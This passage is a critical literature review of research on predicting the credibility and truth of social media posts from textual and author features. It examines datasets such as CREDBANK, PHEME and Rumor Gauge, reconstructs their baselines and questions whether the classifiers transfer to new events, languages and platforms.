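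These figures are better than those for complete topics, which is odd because the classifier had less data. The news filter may have removed some of the difficult cases. The researchers also say that they used the same topics as before, and they describe no held-out set. If the classifier had trained on the complete version of a topic, the early version was not new to it. The two versions were also similar, as only three of the 16 features that the credibility classifier used had a significantly different distribution before the burst.

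Castillo and colleagues conclude that early prediction is possible. They may be right, but showing it would require a test on topics that the classifier had never seen in any form. In the comparison, tweets posted before the burst contained more links, hashtags and exclamation marks, so the same topic can get a different score depending on when a program analyses it.

### Ranking single posts

Gupta and Kumaraguru (2012), in *@Twitter Credibility Ranking of Tweets on Events #breakingnews*, studied single tweets rather than topics. They chose 14 news events from July and August 2011, such as the riots in the UK and Hurricane Irene, and drew 500 tweets from each. Three annotators judged every tweet with the help of a short description of the event and links to two news articles about it, so they were better informed than most readers. The researchers dropped the tweets that annotators skipped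 or disagreed about completely, which left 5,578.

About half of the tweets were related to the event but contained no information about it, and around 14% were spam. About 30% contained information, and annotators considered 17% credible. Links were more common in tweets about ordinary news (51%) than in tweets about crises (31%). Gupta and Kumaraguru suggest that in a sudden crisis, few outside pages exist to link to yet. A missing link is therefore a weaker reason to doubt a tweet in the first hours after an earthquake than after a company takeover.

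In one study, researchers trained a program to rank tweets by credibility rather than classify them. They compared its rankings with Twitter's own order at the time, which was newest first. Rankings based on features of the message, such as its length, links and special symbols, did better than Twitter's order. Adding features of the author improved the rankings further, and so did moving up tweets that shared frequent words with the other top results.

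The scoring affects what this success means. The researchers gave each tweet a grade from 4 to 0, and the measure they used, normalised discounted cumulative gain, adds up

(2^grade − 1) / log₂(1 + position)

over the top of the list and divides the total by that of a perfect ranking. The table shows what a tweet in first place would contribute to the sum.

| Annotators' judgement | Grade | Contribution in first place |
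|---|---|---|
| Credible | 4 | 15 |
| Maybe credible | 3 | 7 |
| Not credible | 2 | 3 |
| Related, but no information | 1 | 1 |
| Spam | 0 | 0 |

A rumour that annotators disbelieved scores three times as high as a harmless comment on the event. A program can therefore do fairly well by ranking informative tweets above chatter and spam, even if it is bad at telling believable information from unbelievable information. Since chatter and spam made up nearly two-thirds of the tweets, much of the improvement may have come from ranking them lower. That would still help someone searching for news, but it has more to do with relevance than credibility.

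### When two surveys disagree

All these studies assume that readers' judgements are stable enough to be worth predicting. Sikdar, Kang and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding Information Credibility on Twitter*, tested this by surveying the same tweets twice. They used 2,000 tweets posted during Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and another 2,000 about Occupy Sandy, the volunteer relief effort that followed.

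In the first survey, 381 participants saw each tweet with its author's picture and repost count. They rated whether the message was credible, whether it was newsworthy and whether the author was credible. In the second, 206 participants saw only the text. They were also told that a credible message is one that states a true fact or is believable, whether it is news or a personal detail.

The two sets of credibility ratings were almost uncorrelated, at 0.04 for the storm tweets and 0.01 for the relief tweets, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But within the first survey, ratings of the message, its newsworthiness and its author correlated at between 0.41 and 0.55. People's answers about newsworthiness may have influenced their answers to the next question.

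Sikdar and colleagues report that the surveys agreed well on newsworthy messages, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.76, but these figures are hard to interpret. Their tables also give a correlation between newsworthiness and the credibility of newsworthy messages, which they could not have calculated from newsworthy messages alone because newsworthiness doesn't vary among them. They presumably included the other messages in some form, in which case the shared newsworthiness rating would produce much of the agreement.

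They then tried to predict the labels from text and author features, including question marks, exclamation marks, pronouns, capitals and links. They also tried reposting as a label, on the theory that people repost what they find credible or interesting. Finally, they compared tweets that were both labelled credible and reposted with tweets that were neither, leaving out the rest.

| Label | Storm: baseline | Storm: accuracy (kappa) | Relief: baseline | Relief: accuracy (kappa) |
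|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible, first survey | 61.4% | 64.2% (0.14) | 60.3% | 60.2% (0.01) |
| Credible, second survey | 71.7% | 71.5% (0.02) | 71.9% | 71.8% (0) |
| Reposted | 64.6% | 87.0% (0.72) | 64.4% | 94.2% (0.88) |
| Credible in second survey and reposted, versus neither | 60.7% | 93.2% (0.86) | 60.2% | 94.8% (0.89) |
| Credible in second survey, among reposted tweets only | 72.4% | 72.6% (0.05) | 74.7% | 72.7% (−0.03) |

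Sikdar and colleagues recommend the combined label. They argue that surveys and reposts are both noisy measures of credibility with unrelated errors, so combining them cancels some of the noise. The accuracy of 93–95% appears to support this.

The high accuracy probably comes from predicting reposts rather than credibility. In the combined label, every tweet in one class was reposted and no tweet in the other was, so a classifier that predicted reposts perfectly would get every case right without any information about credibility. The last row of the table separates the two by including only reposted tweets, and there the features do no better than the baseline.

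The survey results count against surface features as credibility signals for single tweets. If two groups of readers disagree on which tweets are credible, no classifier can match both. The labels may be more at fault than the features, since a tweet gives a stranger very little to judge, and each one in the second survey needed only three ratings. Labels for whole topics should be less noisy, because workers see ten tweets instead of one.

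### CREDBANK and its language study

Using more raters also helps. For *CREDBANK*, Mitra and Gilbert (2015) had 30 Mechanical Turk workers rate each of 1,049 events. They tracked more than a billion tweets over 96 days. A program grouped words that occurred together into candidate events, and workers removed the candidates that were not events. Within hours of an event appearing, other workers read the results of a live Twitter search for it, rated its accuracy on a five-point scale and gave a reason. The collection contains about 60 million tweets.

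Studies that begin with a list of known rumours can only find cues that distinguish the kind of rumour that became famous. Mitra and Gilbert avoided this weakness by having workers rate every event that came through the system. They also found that the workers' average rating approximated the judgements of reference librarians at a university. About 24% of events did not count as credible under a rule that 70% of raters must agree. This figure reflects what people believed within hours of the event, and some of the doubted reports may have turned out to be true.

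The language study based on this collection appears in Mitra's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Social Media Credibility* (2017). It sorts events into four credibility classes, from low to perfect, by the share of raters who chose "certainly accurate". A model then predicts the class from the wording of the tweets and their replies. Sahasrabudhe's *Reflection #3*, a summary of the study written for a class, puts the number of event streams at around 1,300.

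The model uses 9,663 linguistic features, far more than the number of events, so ordinary regression could fit the training data perfectly by chance. Mitra therefore used penalised regression, which lowers a model's score for large weights, so a word keeps a sizeable weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Of the features, 9,659 are words from existing lists, such as lists of emotional or subjective words. The other four include hashtags and question tags, according to Sahasrabudhe. The study is thus mostly about vocabulary, and only a small part of it concerns features that a program can count without a word list. Subjective language explained the most, according to Juneja's *Reflection #3*, another student's summary from the same course.

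Mitra's classifier does significantly better than two baselines, random guessing and random guessing weighted by how common each class is. Both are easier to beat than the majority baseline, which always chooses the largest class. If the four classes made up 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% of events (invented figures), weighted guessing would be right 34% of the time (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²), and the majority baseline 50% of the time. Some of the reported accuracy scores also give partial credit for predictions that are one or two classes off. This is reasonable for ordered classes, but it makes those scores hard to compare with the 62% from 2013.

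TNW (2017) reports that longer replies and reposts went with higher credibility, which agrees with the 2013 finding that believed topics had longer tweets. However, events with *more* reposts had lower credibility. In the 2011 study, many reposts were a sign of a credible topic, even though both collections were of English tweets and were made a few years apart. Mitra suggested to TNW that people might repost heavily to try to make sense of an uncertain situation together.

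### What changes readers' minds

All the studies so far show only that features and belief occur together. Links may persuade readers, but news coverage could also explain the pattern. An event that newspapers cover will attract links to the coverage, and readers may believe a post about it because they have heard of the event elsewhere. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to change one feature and keep everything else the same.

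Castillo and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Schmierbach and Oeldorf-Hirsch in which participants read the same news headline as part of a traditional news site, a blog or Twitter. Participants found it significantly less credible on Twitter. The headline's surface features were identical in all three versions, so a classifier that uses only the text could not predict the difference.

Morris, Counts and colleagues (2012), in *Tweeting is Believing?*, combined a survey with two experiments. In the survey, the features that users considered relevant to credibility did not match those that search engines displayed with a tweet. In the experiments, participants rated tweets that varied in features such as the profile picture or the content. The researchers concluded that the usual display gave readers too little to judge by, and that more information about the author would help.

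Kang, Höllerer and O'Donovan (2015), in *Believe it or Not?*, compared platforms directly. They showed screenshots of Twitter or Reddit to 102 people who knew the site well, and asked them to click on three things that affected their impression of the information, for better or worse. Participants rated the size of each effect from 0 to 5. Metadata, such as repost counts, received 73.5% of the clicks and images 18.6%, leaving about 8% for the text and the source together.

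Participants rated text higher on Reddit than on Twitter, but rated images about the same on both. Kang and colleagues had expected consistent ratings across platforms and reported that the results disproved this, although they call the effects "portable" in their abstract. They think Reddit's longer posts probably explain the difference. If so, a text feature could matter more on a forum than on Twitter simply because forum readers have more text to look at.

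This was not a controlled experiment, because nobody altered the posts and different people judged the two sites. The researchers left a version with artificially controlled content for later work. People are also not very good at reporting what influences them. In a separate survey of 81 Twitter users by the same researchers, respondents named content and source as the most important factors, but the clicks did not support this.

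### Judging a post by one element

Zubiaga and Ji (2013), in *Tweet, but Verify*, come closest to testing writing quality on its own. They gathered 332 pictures tweeted during Hurricane Sandy, each in at least 100 tweets. Professionals had already investigated the pictures and found that 216 were real and 116 were fake.

Some Mechanical Turk workers saw only the author's name, picture, description and follower counts, others only the tweet's text, and others only its photograph. In a separate task, workers rated the writing, giving high marks for correct spelling, good grammar and a formal style. In the last task, they judged the tweet as it would appear on Twitter. Nine people rated each element from 1 to 5, and an average above 3.5 counted as "real".

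The table shows how often each element passed this test. The figures for fake pictures follow from the precision and recall that Zubiaga and Ji report.

| Element | Real pictures above 3.5 | Fake pictures above 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the writing | 58% | 53% |
| Plausibility of the text | 88% | 55% |
| Photograph | 83% | 33% |
| Author details | 55% | 18% |
| Whole tweet | 93% | 34% |

Tweets with real pictures were hardly better written than tweets with fake ones. If a program accepted only the well-written tweets, 67% of their pictures would be real, compared with 65% if it picked tweets at random. Zubiaga and Ji point out that even honest witnesses to a natural disaster may be typing quickly on a phone.

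Writing quality also had little to do with belief. Of all the elements, it correlated least with the rating of the whole tweet. This is some evidence against the assumption that readers mark a post down for bad spelling, at least when the post has a dramatic photograph. Spelling may well matter more in text-only posts.

Author details were the most useful for rejecting fake pictures. Workers who saw the whole tweet accepted 39 fakes, 31 of which would have been rejected on the author details alone, but so would nearly half of the real pictures. The ratings based on author details were rather inconsistent between workers, as were most of the others.

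Seeing more tweets about a fake picture made readers more likely to believe it. For 161 of the pictures, workers read the original tweet and then other people's tweets about the same picture. They gave 71% of the fakes a higher credibility rating than workers who had seen only the original text. Many of the features in the 2011 study summarise a whole topic, and workers labelled each topic after reading ten tweets about it, so the same effect may have contributed to some of its "almost certainly true" labels.

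Professionals had checked the pictures in this study, so the workers' verdicts can be compared with the professionals' findings. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the workers' verdicts on whole tweets would score 100% against their labels, but it would match the professionals' findings on only 278 of the 332 pictures (84%) and would pass a third of the fakes as real.

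## Studies that use checked facts as the label

Checking claims takes so much work that most datasets with verified labels cover few claims, and several well-known studies of rumours do not compare true claims with false ones.

### Reactions to claims after the Chilean earthquake

Castillo and colleagues chose the seven truths and seven false rumours from the 2010 earthquake by hand. Each case had to have roughly 1,000 tweets or more and a reliable outside source that established whether the claim was true. The researchers discarded identical reposts and sorted the remaining tweets by whether the author affirmed, denied or questioned the claim.

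Denials distinguish tweets about false rumours from tweets about truths better than questions do. Denials made up 53.8% of the tweets about false rumours and 0.3% of those about truths, while questions made up 13.9% and 2.6%. However, 605 of the 836 denials concerned a single rumour, a false tsunami warning for Valparaíso. Without it, denials fall to 26% of the tweets about false rumours and questions rise to 22%.

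The individual cases show the same difference. At least 27% of the tweets about each false rumour were denials, except for the false report of looting in Santiago, while no true report had more than 3%. There were seven false rumours in total. Questions are a less reliable signal. Users questioned three of the false rumours less often than a true report of a fire in a university's chemistry faculty, which four of 42 tweets questioned.

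These percentages measure how people reacted to a claim, not how the original claim was written. For example, a tweet announcing that a volcano has become active contains no denial or question, even if the announcement is false. The counts don't show whether the 502 tweets affirming false rumours differed in style from the 1,123 affirming true claims. The choice of cases may also exaggerate the difference in reactions, because a false rumour is easier to find and recognise as false when many people have denied it.

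A program must recognise denials before it can use them. Qazvinian, Rosengren and colleagues (2011) studied this problem in *Rumor has it*, using 10,417 tweets that matched searches for five rumours, such as the false claim that Barack Obama is a Muslim. Annotators judged that 6,774 of the tweets were about the rumour itself. In 2,971 of these the user endorsed the rumour, and in the other 3,803 the user denied it, questioned it or took no side. A classifier that always chose the larger group would therefore be right 56% of the time.

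A classifier using single words and word pairs identified the endorsements with 93.4% accuracy. Part-of-speech patterns alone reached 74.2%, the content of linked pages 66.4% and hashtags 58.9%. The words people wrote therefore contributed much more to accuracy than features a program can count without knowing the words.

The 93% figure measures how accurately the classifier detects agreement with a claim, and somebody still has to establish that the claim is false. It could be mistaken for accuracy at detecting false posts because the urban-legends website that supplied the five rumours rated none of them as fully true. The figure may also be too high, because the collection includes reposts and Qazvinian and colleagues describe no step that kept copies of one message from appearing in both the training and test data. In a related task, finding the tweets that were about the Obama rumour,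 they started with training data from the other four rumours and needed about 2,000 labelled Obama tweets to reach 80% accuracy.

Denials are also of little use as a warning if they arrive after the correction. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016) studied 330 Twitter conversations, containing 4,842 tweets, about rumours from nine events. Their dataset is part of the PHEME collection. Journalists on the team labelled each rumour true, false or unresolved and marked the tweet that settled it, if there was one. Before that tweet, users tended to support rumours of every kind. They distinguished true from false reasonably well only afterwards, when they could repeat what others had established.

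Zubiaga and colleagues report a 1:1 ratio of supporting to denying tweets for false rumours in Chile. They contrast this with a study of three false rumours about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, where the ratios were 44:1, 18:1 and 5:1. Excluding the Valparaíso warning raises the Chilean ratio to about 2:1. Chile therefore looks more like a typical case with one unusual rumour than an example of a crowd correcting itself.

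### True and false rumours before verification

*Rumor Gauge* (Vosoughi, Mohsenvand and Roy, 2017) is a fairer test because it uses only tweets posted before the first trusted verification of each rumour. It covers 209 Twitter rumours, 113 false and 96 true, each with at least 1,000 tweets remaining. At least three trustworthy sources, such as major news organisations, had to agree on each verdict.

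The method uses two statistical models, one trained on the true rumours and the other on the false ones. Each model describes how a rumour's features change over time, and a new rumour gets the label of the model that fits it better. The table shows the accuracy with different features when each rumour in turn is left out of training and used for testing.

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always answering "false") | 54% |
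| Share of tweets with tentative words, such as "maybe" | 56% |
| Formality of the language | 57% |
| Share of tweets with a link | 58% |
| Share of tweets with a negation, such as "not" | 61% |
| Four language features together | 64% |
| Six author features together | 65% |
| Seven features of the spread, including links | 70% |
| All 17 features | 75% |

With 209 rumours, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. Classifying by links got roughly eight more rumours right than always giving the same answer, a difference that could easily be chance. The results for formality and tentative words could easily be chance too. The figure for all four language features may also be slightly high, because the researchers kept only the features that passed a significance test, apparently on the same 209 rumours.

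Negation did best among the language features, but it too largely measures people's reactions to a rumour. Vosoughi and colleagues explain that some people refute a false rumour from the start, and that the feature picks up their tweets. This finding is more useful than the one from Chile because the refutations came before any trusted source had ruled on the rumour. It still provides little information about the writing style of the people spreading the rumour.

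The researchers also trained a classifier on the features from the 2011 Twitter study. It reached 64%, close to the 62% that Castillo and colleagues reported in 2013 for predicting readers' judgements. The rumours and methods differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but these results don't suggest that the features predict truth much better than they predict belief.

The full model barely beat the baseline until half the time to verification had passed, and false rumours took 67 hours on average to resolve, compared with 29 for true ones.

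False rumours tended to be either more or less formal than other tweets about the same event. The formality measure combines swearing, abbreviations, emoticons, word length and grammatical complexity. Logistic regression gives formality a single weight, so it can't treat both extremes as suspicious unless the programmer adds a feature for distance from the middle. Vosoughi and colleagues suggest that the formal false rumours are malicious and the informal ones careless, but they did not test this, which would require knowing what the posters intended.

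The mix of true and false claims depends heavily on who collects them. In the Rumor Gauge data, 74 of the 150 rumours from the fact-checking sites Snopes and FactCheck.org were true. Chua and Banerjee, in *Linguistic predictors of rumor veracity on the Internet*, used 2,391 rumours from Snopes. About 20% of these were true, so the majority baseline is about 80%, compared with 54% for Rumor Gauge. They fitted a logistic regression to word-category counts and report that it performed generally well.

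### Rumours compared with news

A rumour is a claim that circulates before anyone has verified it, and it may turn out to be true. A classifier trained to separate rumours from other news therefore does not quite predict whether a claim is true.

Kwon, Cha and Jung (2017), in *Rumor Detection over Varying Time Windows*, counted a claim as a rumour only if it proved false or was still unverified at the time of the study, which excludes leaks that companies later confirmed. They took 60 rumours from two websites about urban legends and 51 news events from outlets such as CNN, and found the matching tweets from 2006 to 2009. They then pooled the tweets about each rumour or news event and ran them through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that calculates the percentage of a text's words that fall into categories such as negations.

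Tweets about rumours contained more first-person singular pronouns ("I", "me"), second-person pronouns, negations and tentative words. These differences held over periods ranging from a rumour's first three days to its first eight weeks. The researchers removed links, hashtags and emoticons before counting, so their language results do not cover those cues.

Classifiers using only language had F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.86. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). A rule that called all 111 events rumours would have a precision of 54% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.70 for the rumour class. If the published scores are also for that class, the classifiers scored 0.10 to 0.16 higher than this rule.

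A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the rumours and the news concern different subjects. *Prominent Features of Rumor Propagation in Online Social Media* (2013) introduced the same group's approach, and a summary by KAIST, the Korean university where Kwon worked, gives one rumour and one non-rumour from that study as examples. The rumour is about Bigfoot, and the non-rumour is about Summize, a search company that Twitter bought. People probably write differently about an ape-like creature than about a corporate acquisition, even when everything they write is accurate.

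The 2013 paper reports precision and recall of 87% to 92% using features of language, timing and network structure. When Vosoughi and colleagues trained a classifier on the same features to separate *true* rumours from false ones, it reached 69%, against a baseline of 54%. They studied different events and used only data from before verification, which may explain part of the drop. But one would also expect a drop if much of the original success came from telling urban legends apart from news.

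The PHEME collection reduces this problem because its rumours and non-rumours come from the same events. For example, the journalists considered some of the tweets about the 2014 Sydney siege to be rumours and others not. *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media* (2016) describes a rumour detector for this kind of data whose features include whether a tweet contains a question mark, again as a possible sign of uncertainty.

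Butt, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *What goes on inside rumour and non-rumour tweets and their reactions*, found the opposite when they compared 2,388 rumour tweets with 4,023 non-rumour tweets from eight PHEME events, using only tweets that started conversations. The non-rumours had more question marks, more question words, and more personal pronouns in the first, second and third person. Pronouns made up 3.2% of the words in non-rumours and 1% in rumours, but the averages for rumours are mostly whole numbers, so rounding may have exaggerated the gap.

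The differences also varied between events. Punctuation as a whole differed significantly in three of the eight events, and function words (such as pronouns, articles and prepositions) in six.

"I" was more common in rumours in one study and less common in the other, probably because the two studies looked at different writers. Kwon and colleagues included everyone who mentioned the rumour, and one of their examples is a user who refuses to believe that an actress has died until the BBC reports it. The PHEME tweets are the starting points of conversations, and in the largest events a tweet needed as many as 100 reposts to be included. Few of those tweets would come from ordinary users wondering whether to believe something.

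Tentative words were more common in rumours in both studies, perhaps because careful authors write "reportedly" when nobody has confirmed a story. If so, tentative words indicate that a claim was unverified when it was posted, which is useful for deciding what to check first, but not that it is false. When Vosoughi and colleagues used them to separate true from false rumours, they added only two percentage points to the baseline.

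### Claims about drug side effects

Researchers can check claims on health forums against medical reference works. In *People on Drugs*, Mukherjee, Weikum and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2014) collected 2.8 million posts by 15,000 members of healthboards.com. They used a program to extract statements that a drug has a particular side effect, and compared those about six families of drugs with the side effects listed on the Mayo Clinic's website. The label applies to the statement, so the same statement gets the same label in a calm post as in a distressed one.

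In the first test, only side effects that the Mayo Clinic lists as common counted as true, so a patient who correctly reported a rare one was marked wrong. The researchers' model, which uses language, each author's record and agreement between authors, averaged 82% accuracy. A standard classifier with the same features reached 78%, and ranking side effects by how often members mentioned them reached 58%.

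The paper does not report a majority baseline for this test, and one is hard to work out. Its count of side effects shows no common ones for two of the six drug families, omeprazole and levothyroxine, which would leave nothing to label as true. Yet the accuracies for those two are 83% and 80%, similar to the others.

Words expressing emotion, such as misery or confidence, were the most informative group of features. Post length came next, ahead of author features and stylistic features, which include pronouns, negations and question words. For the anxiety drug alprazolam (Xanax), each group alone had an F1 of only 0.51 to 0.55, while all the groups together reached 0.70.

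Mukherjee and colleagues interpret the result for length as a sign that short posts stick to the facts and long ones digress into feelings. Weerkamp and de Rijke had instead assumed that greater length was a sign of credibility in blog posts. Both assumptions seem reasonable for the texts they cover, which is a reason to doubt that one rule for length will work everywhere.

The paper also reports the direction of individual cues, but from a preliminary experiment in which the researchers predicted a different label, the number of "thanks" votes a member received per post. Words that draw conclusions, such as "therefore", were associated with more thanks, while hypothetical statements, doubts and questions were associated with fewer. The researchers point out that members may thank someone for being kind, whether or not the information is correct. They did not use the weights from this experiment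 in the main model.

In a second test, the researchers also counted less common side effects as true. Accuracy for alprazolam fell from 79% to 75%, which they attribute to the new labels conflicting with the language patterns the model had learned. Patients with anxiety disorders report many side effects, often in emotional terms, and some of those reports are correct. A model that has learned to associate emotional language with false reports will tend to reject these correct ones too.

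### Lies and honest mistakes

The idea that false statements have a recognisable style comes partly from research on lying. *Lying Words* (Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2003) used a word-counting program to analyse true and deceptive statements from five samples. Liars referred to themselves and to other people less often than truth-tellers did, and used more negative emotion words. The program distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 67% accuracy when the topic was constant and 61% overall, compared with about 50% for guessing. One explanation for the fewer self-references is that liars try to distance themselves from what they are saying.

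Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2015) combined 44 studies of this kind in *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?*. They too found that liars distanced themselves from events and expressed more negative emotion, but the overall effect was small and varied with factors such as the type of event and the liar's motivation. By convention, a small effect is a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.56, barely better than chance (0.5), if the cue follows a bell curve in both groups. Liars did not sound more uncertain than truth-tellers, which is another reason to doubt that tentative words indicate falsehood.

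These findings apply to people who know they are saying something untrue. Inventing details takes effort, and a liar may feel guilty or want to avoid responsibility. Any of these could affect their choice of words. Someone who passes on a false rumour in good faith has none of these problems. The user of the Qatar Living forum who wrote that a visit visa lasts nine months probably believed it, and would have used the same wording if they had believed it lasted six.

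Many false posts, perhaps most, are likely to be honest mistakes. Fact-checks can't show the proportion, because they establish whether a claim is wrong but not whether its author knew. Zubiaga and colleagues found that news organisations usually posted statements that appeared certain and came with evidence, yet these often proved to be unverified and gave rise to false rumours. The posts sounded confident because their authors were confident. Reposting makes lying even harder to detect, because thousands of sincere people can pass on a liar's words unchanged.

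The pronoun results show why matching a prediction from research on lying is weak evidence of lying. Butt and colleagues found fewer first-person pronouns in rumours, as that research would predict. But the rumours were merely unverified, and many of the people posting them were presumably trying to report the news. An impersonal news style would produce the same pattern without any deception.

The linguists Grieve and Woodfield, whose work Srba and colleagues summarise, make the best case for a link between falsehood and style. They argue that deceptive news differs systematically from genuine news in register, the variety of language people use for a particular purpose, because a reporter who wants to deceive has a different purpose from one who wants to inform. Their evidence is the work of Jayson Blair, a New York Times reporter who fabricated stories. His false articles packed in less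 information and sounded less confident than his genuine ones.

Comparing articles by one reporter for one newspaper removes many differences between authors and publications that could otherwise explain the result, but the result could still be a habit of Blair's. Srba and colleagues note this limit and suggest extending the approach to larger collections on varied topics. Even if other dishonest reporters showed the same pattern, it would be hard to see in a 20-word tweet, which leaves little room to be vague. The argument also depends on intent, so it gives no reason to expect a different register in honest mistakes.

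### Directions compared

The table compares the main cues, including those from studies of readers' judgements. "Unverified" means the claim had not been confirmed when people posted it.

| Feature | Direction | Dataset | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the claim | More for false rumours | 14 claims, Chile (Castillo and colleagues) | Truth |
| Denials of the claim | More for false rumours | 14 claims, Chile (Castillo and colleagues) | Truth |
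| Negations | More for false rumours | 209 Twitter rumours (Vosoughi and colleagues) | Truth |
| Formality | Very high or very low for false rumours | 209 Twitter rumours (Vosoughi and colleagues) | Truth |
| Negations | More for rumours | 111 Twitter events (Kwon and colleagues) | False or unverified, versus news |
| "I" and "you" | More for rumours | 111 Twitter events (Kwon and colleagues) | False or unverified, versus news |
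| Tentative words | More for rumours | 111 Twitter events (Kwon and colleagues) | False or unverified, versus news |
| Negations | Fewer in rumours | PHEME, eight events (Butt and colleagues) | Unverified, versus other tweets |
| Personal pronouns | Fewer in rumours | PHEME, eight events (Butt and colleagues) | Unverified, versus other tweets |
| Question marks | Fewer in rumours | PHEME, eight events (Butt and colleagues) | Unverified, versus other tweets |
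| Tentative words | More in rumours | PHEME, eight events (Butt and colleagues) | Unverified, versus other tweets |
| References to oneself | Fewer in lies | Five samples (Newman and colleagues) | Deliberate lie, versus truth |
| Doubts and questions | Fewer thanks | Health forum (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Readers' thanks |
| Question marks; first- and third-person pronouns | More in doubted topics | 288 Twitter topics (Castillo and colleagues) | Readers' judgement |
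| Links | More in believed topics | 288 Twitter topics (Castillo and colleagues) | Readers' judgement |

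## Tests of the same features on a new event, language or platform

These conflicting directions come from studies that counted different things and used different labels, so it is hard to tell which cues would transfer. A better test applies the same features to different posts. Researchers have tried this with new events, a new language and new platforms, but few of their test sets are large enough to support firm conclusions.

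### New events on Twitter

One of the first fake-picture detectors was trained on tweets about Hurricane Sandy and did very well on other tweets about the storm. According to Boididou (2017), this result is too optimistic because content from the same event appeared in both the training and test data. People who share the same fake picture often use similar words and hashtags, so a classifier can score well by recognising tweets about that picture.

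Wen, Su and Yu (2018), in *Cross-Lingual Cross-Platform Rumor Verification Pivoting on Multimedia Content*, compared detectors on 15,629 tweets about 17 events, all with images or videos. The tweets came from a 2015 competition run by MediaEval, a multimedia benchmarking organisation. Two of the best entries, MCG-ICT and CERTH-UNITN, use features of the tweet and its author, such as the number of hashtags in the tweet and the number of friends the author has. When trained on 11 events and tested on the other six, as the competition required, they had F1 scores of 0.942 and 0.911 for fake tweets. When Wen and colleagues instead held out one event at a time and averaged the results, the scores were 0.756 and 0.693.

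The weighting probably explains more of this drop than the newness of the events, since the test events were new under the competition's rules too. Of the 2,564 fake tweets in the competition's test events, 1,786 belong to one event, listed as "Syrian boy", which has no real tweets and which both systems classified almost perfectly. Averaging by event reduces its weight to one seventeenth.

A baseline that labels every tweet fake would average 0.85 over all 17 events, calculated from the published counts, which is higher than either system's average. It scores a perfect 1 on 12 of the events because they contain only fake tweets. Only the other five events test whether the features can separate real from fake tweets about the same event.

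| Event | Share of fakes | F1, always "fake" | F1, MCG-ICT | F1, CERTH-UNITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Sandy | 54% | 0.704 | 0.594 | 0.718 |
| Boston Marathon bombing | 35% | 0.524 | 0.494 | 0.745 |
| Solar eclipse | 49% | 0.662 | 0.655 | 0.754 |
| Nepal earthquake | 26% | 0.415 | 0.330 | 0.419 |
| Garissa attack | 8% | 0.141 | 0.130 | 0.156 |

CERTH-UNITN beat the constant rule clearly in two of these events and barely in three, while MCG-ICT did not beat it in any. The constant rule never misses a fake, which raises its F1 for fakes, so a lower score doesn't prove that the features are worthless. CERTH-UNITN also retrains on its own predictions, which may help it adjust to an unfamiliar event.

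Wen and colleagues instead compare a tweet with the titles of web pages that use the same picture. Four of the six features most strongly correlated with the labels were such comparisons. The method averages 0.822 over all 17 events, well above the two older systems. But over the five mixed events it averages 0.50, compared with 0.49 for the constant rule and 0.56 for CERTH-UNITN.

### From English trends to Spanish earthquake tweets

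When Castillo and colleagues applied their English classifiers to the Chilean earthquake, the language, the method of grouping tweets and the meaning of the labels all changed. The training topics came from a burst detector's output over two ordinary months. That output was not available for the days after the earthquake, so the researchers grouped those tweets with a clustering program. The training labels recorded whether readers believed a topic, while the test labels recorded whether a cluster spread a confirmed truth or a false rumour, so the test measured how well classifiers trained to predict belief could predict truth.

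The researchers say they used only language-independent features. Four of the 16 features in their English credibility classifier count pronouns or sentiment words, which requires a word list for each language, so they presumably left those out. Links, message length, question marks and exclamation marks can be measured without a word list.

The researchers began with a sample of 562 clusters, chosen to include many that the first classifier had marked as news. Six people, graduate students in Chile and the researchers themselves, labelled the clusters, and three of them had to agree on each label. Only 224 clusters had a topic coherent enough to use, and the evaluators agreed that 34 of these were news. The final set contained 27 confirmed truths and three false rumours.

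Castillo and colleagues do not report the number of correct answers, but it follows from their recall rates. The recall of 0.962 for credible clusters corresponds to 26 of 27 correct, and the recall of 0.334 for the others corresponds to one of three.

| | Classifier answers "credible" | Classifier answers "not credible" |
|---|---|---|
| 27 confirmed truths | 26 | 1 |
| 3 false rumours | 2 | 1 |

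The paper's precision figures of 0.928 and 0.5 confirm this reconstruction, since 26 of 28 is 0.929 and one of two is 0.5. The classifier labeled 27 of the 30 clusters correctly (90%), the same number as a rule that always answers "credible".

Accuracy alone slightly understates the classifier's performance, because the constant rule would never have caught a false rumour. The classifier's kappa is 0.35, compared with 0 for the rule. But the evidence for this advantage is a single cluster, the only one of three false rumours that the classifier caught. The 95% confidence interval for the share it would catch is therefore 1% to 91%. Estimating that share to within ten percentage points would take about 100 false rumours.

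The AUC of 0.82 means that the truth had the higher score in about 67 of the 81 possible pairs of a truth and a rumour. The rumour that the classifier caught scored lower than at least 26 of the 27 truths. For the two rumours it missed, the truth scored higher in about 40 of the 54 pairs, so on average they scored lower than roughly three-quarters of the truths. A stricter cut-off might have caught them too, while also rejecting some true reports.

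Scores assigned at random would produce an AUC this high about 4% of the time, so there is some evidence that the ranking is better than chance. But each rumour determines a third of the AUC, so replacing one rumour could have changed it a lot. The same approach had an AUC of only 0.64 on English topics, so it would be surprising if it really worked better in another language, during a disaster and with a different kind of label.

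Castillo and colleagues also found that the features used for credibility had quite similar distributions in the two collections. This suggests that the features were counted consistently, but it doesn't show that each one was still associated with credibility in the same direction.

The *news* classifier was tested on a larger set. By the same reconstruction, it classified 37 of 49 clusters correctly (76%), while labeling every cluster "news" would have been correct for 34 (69%). Its accuracy on English topics had been 80%.

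The researchers conclude that their approach is effective, but I think their credibility test is too small to distinguish a classifier that transfers well from one that hardly transfers.

### From Twitter to the Qatar Living forum

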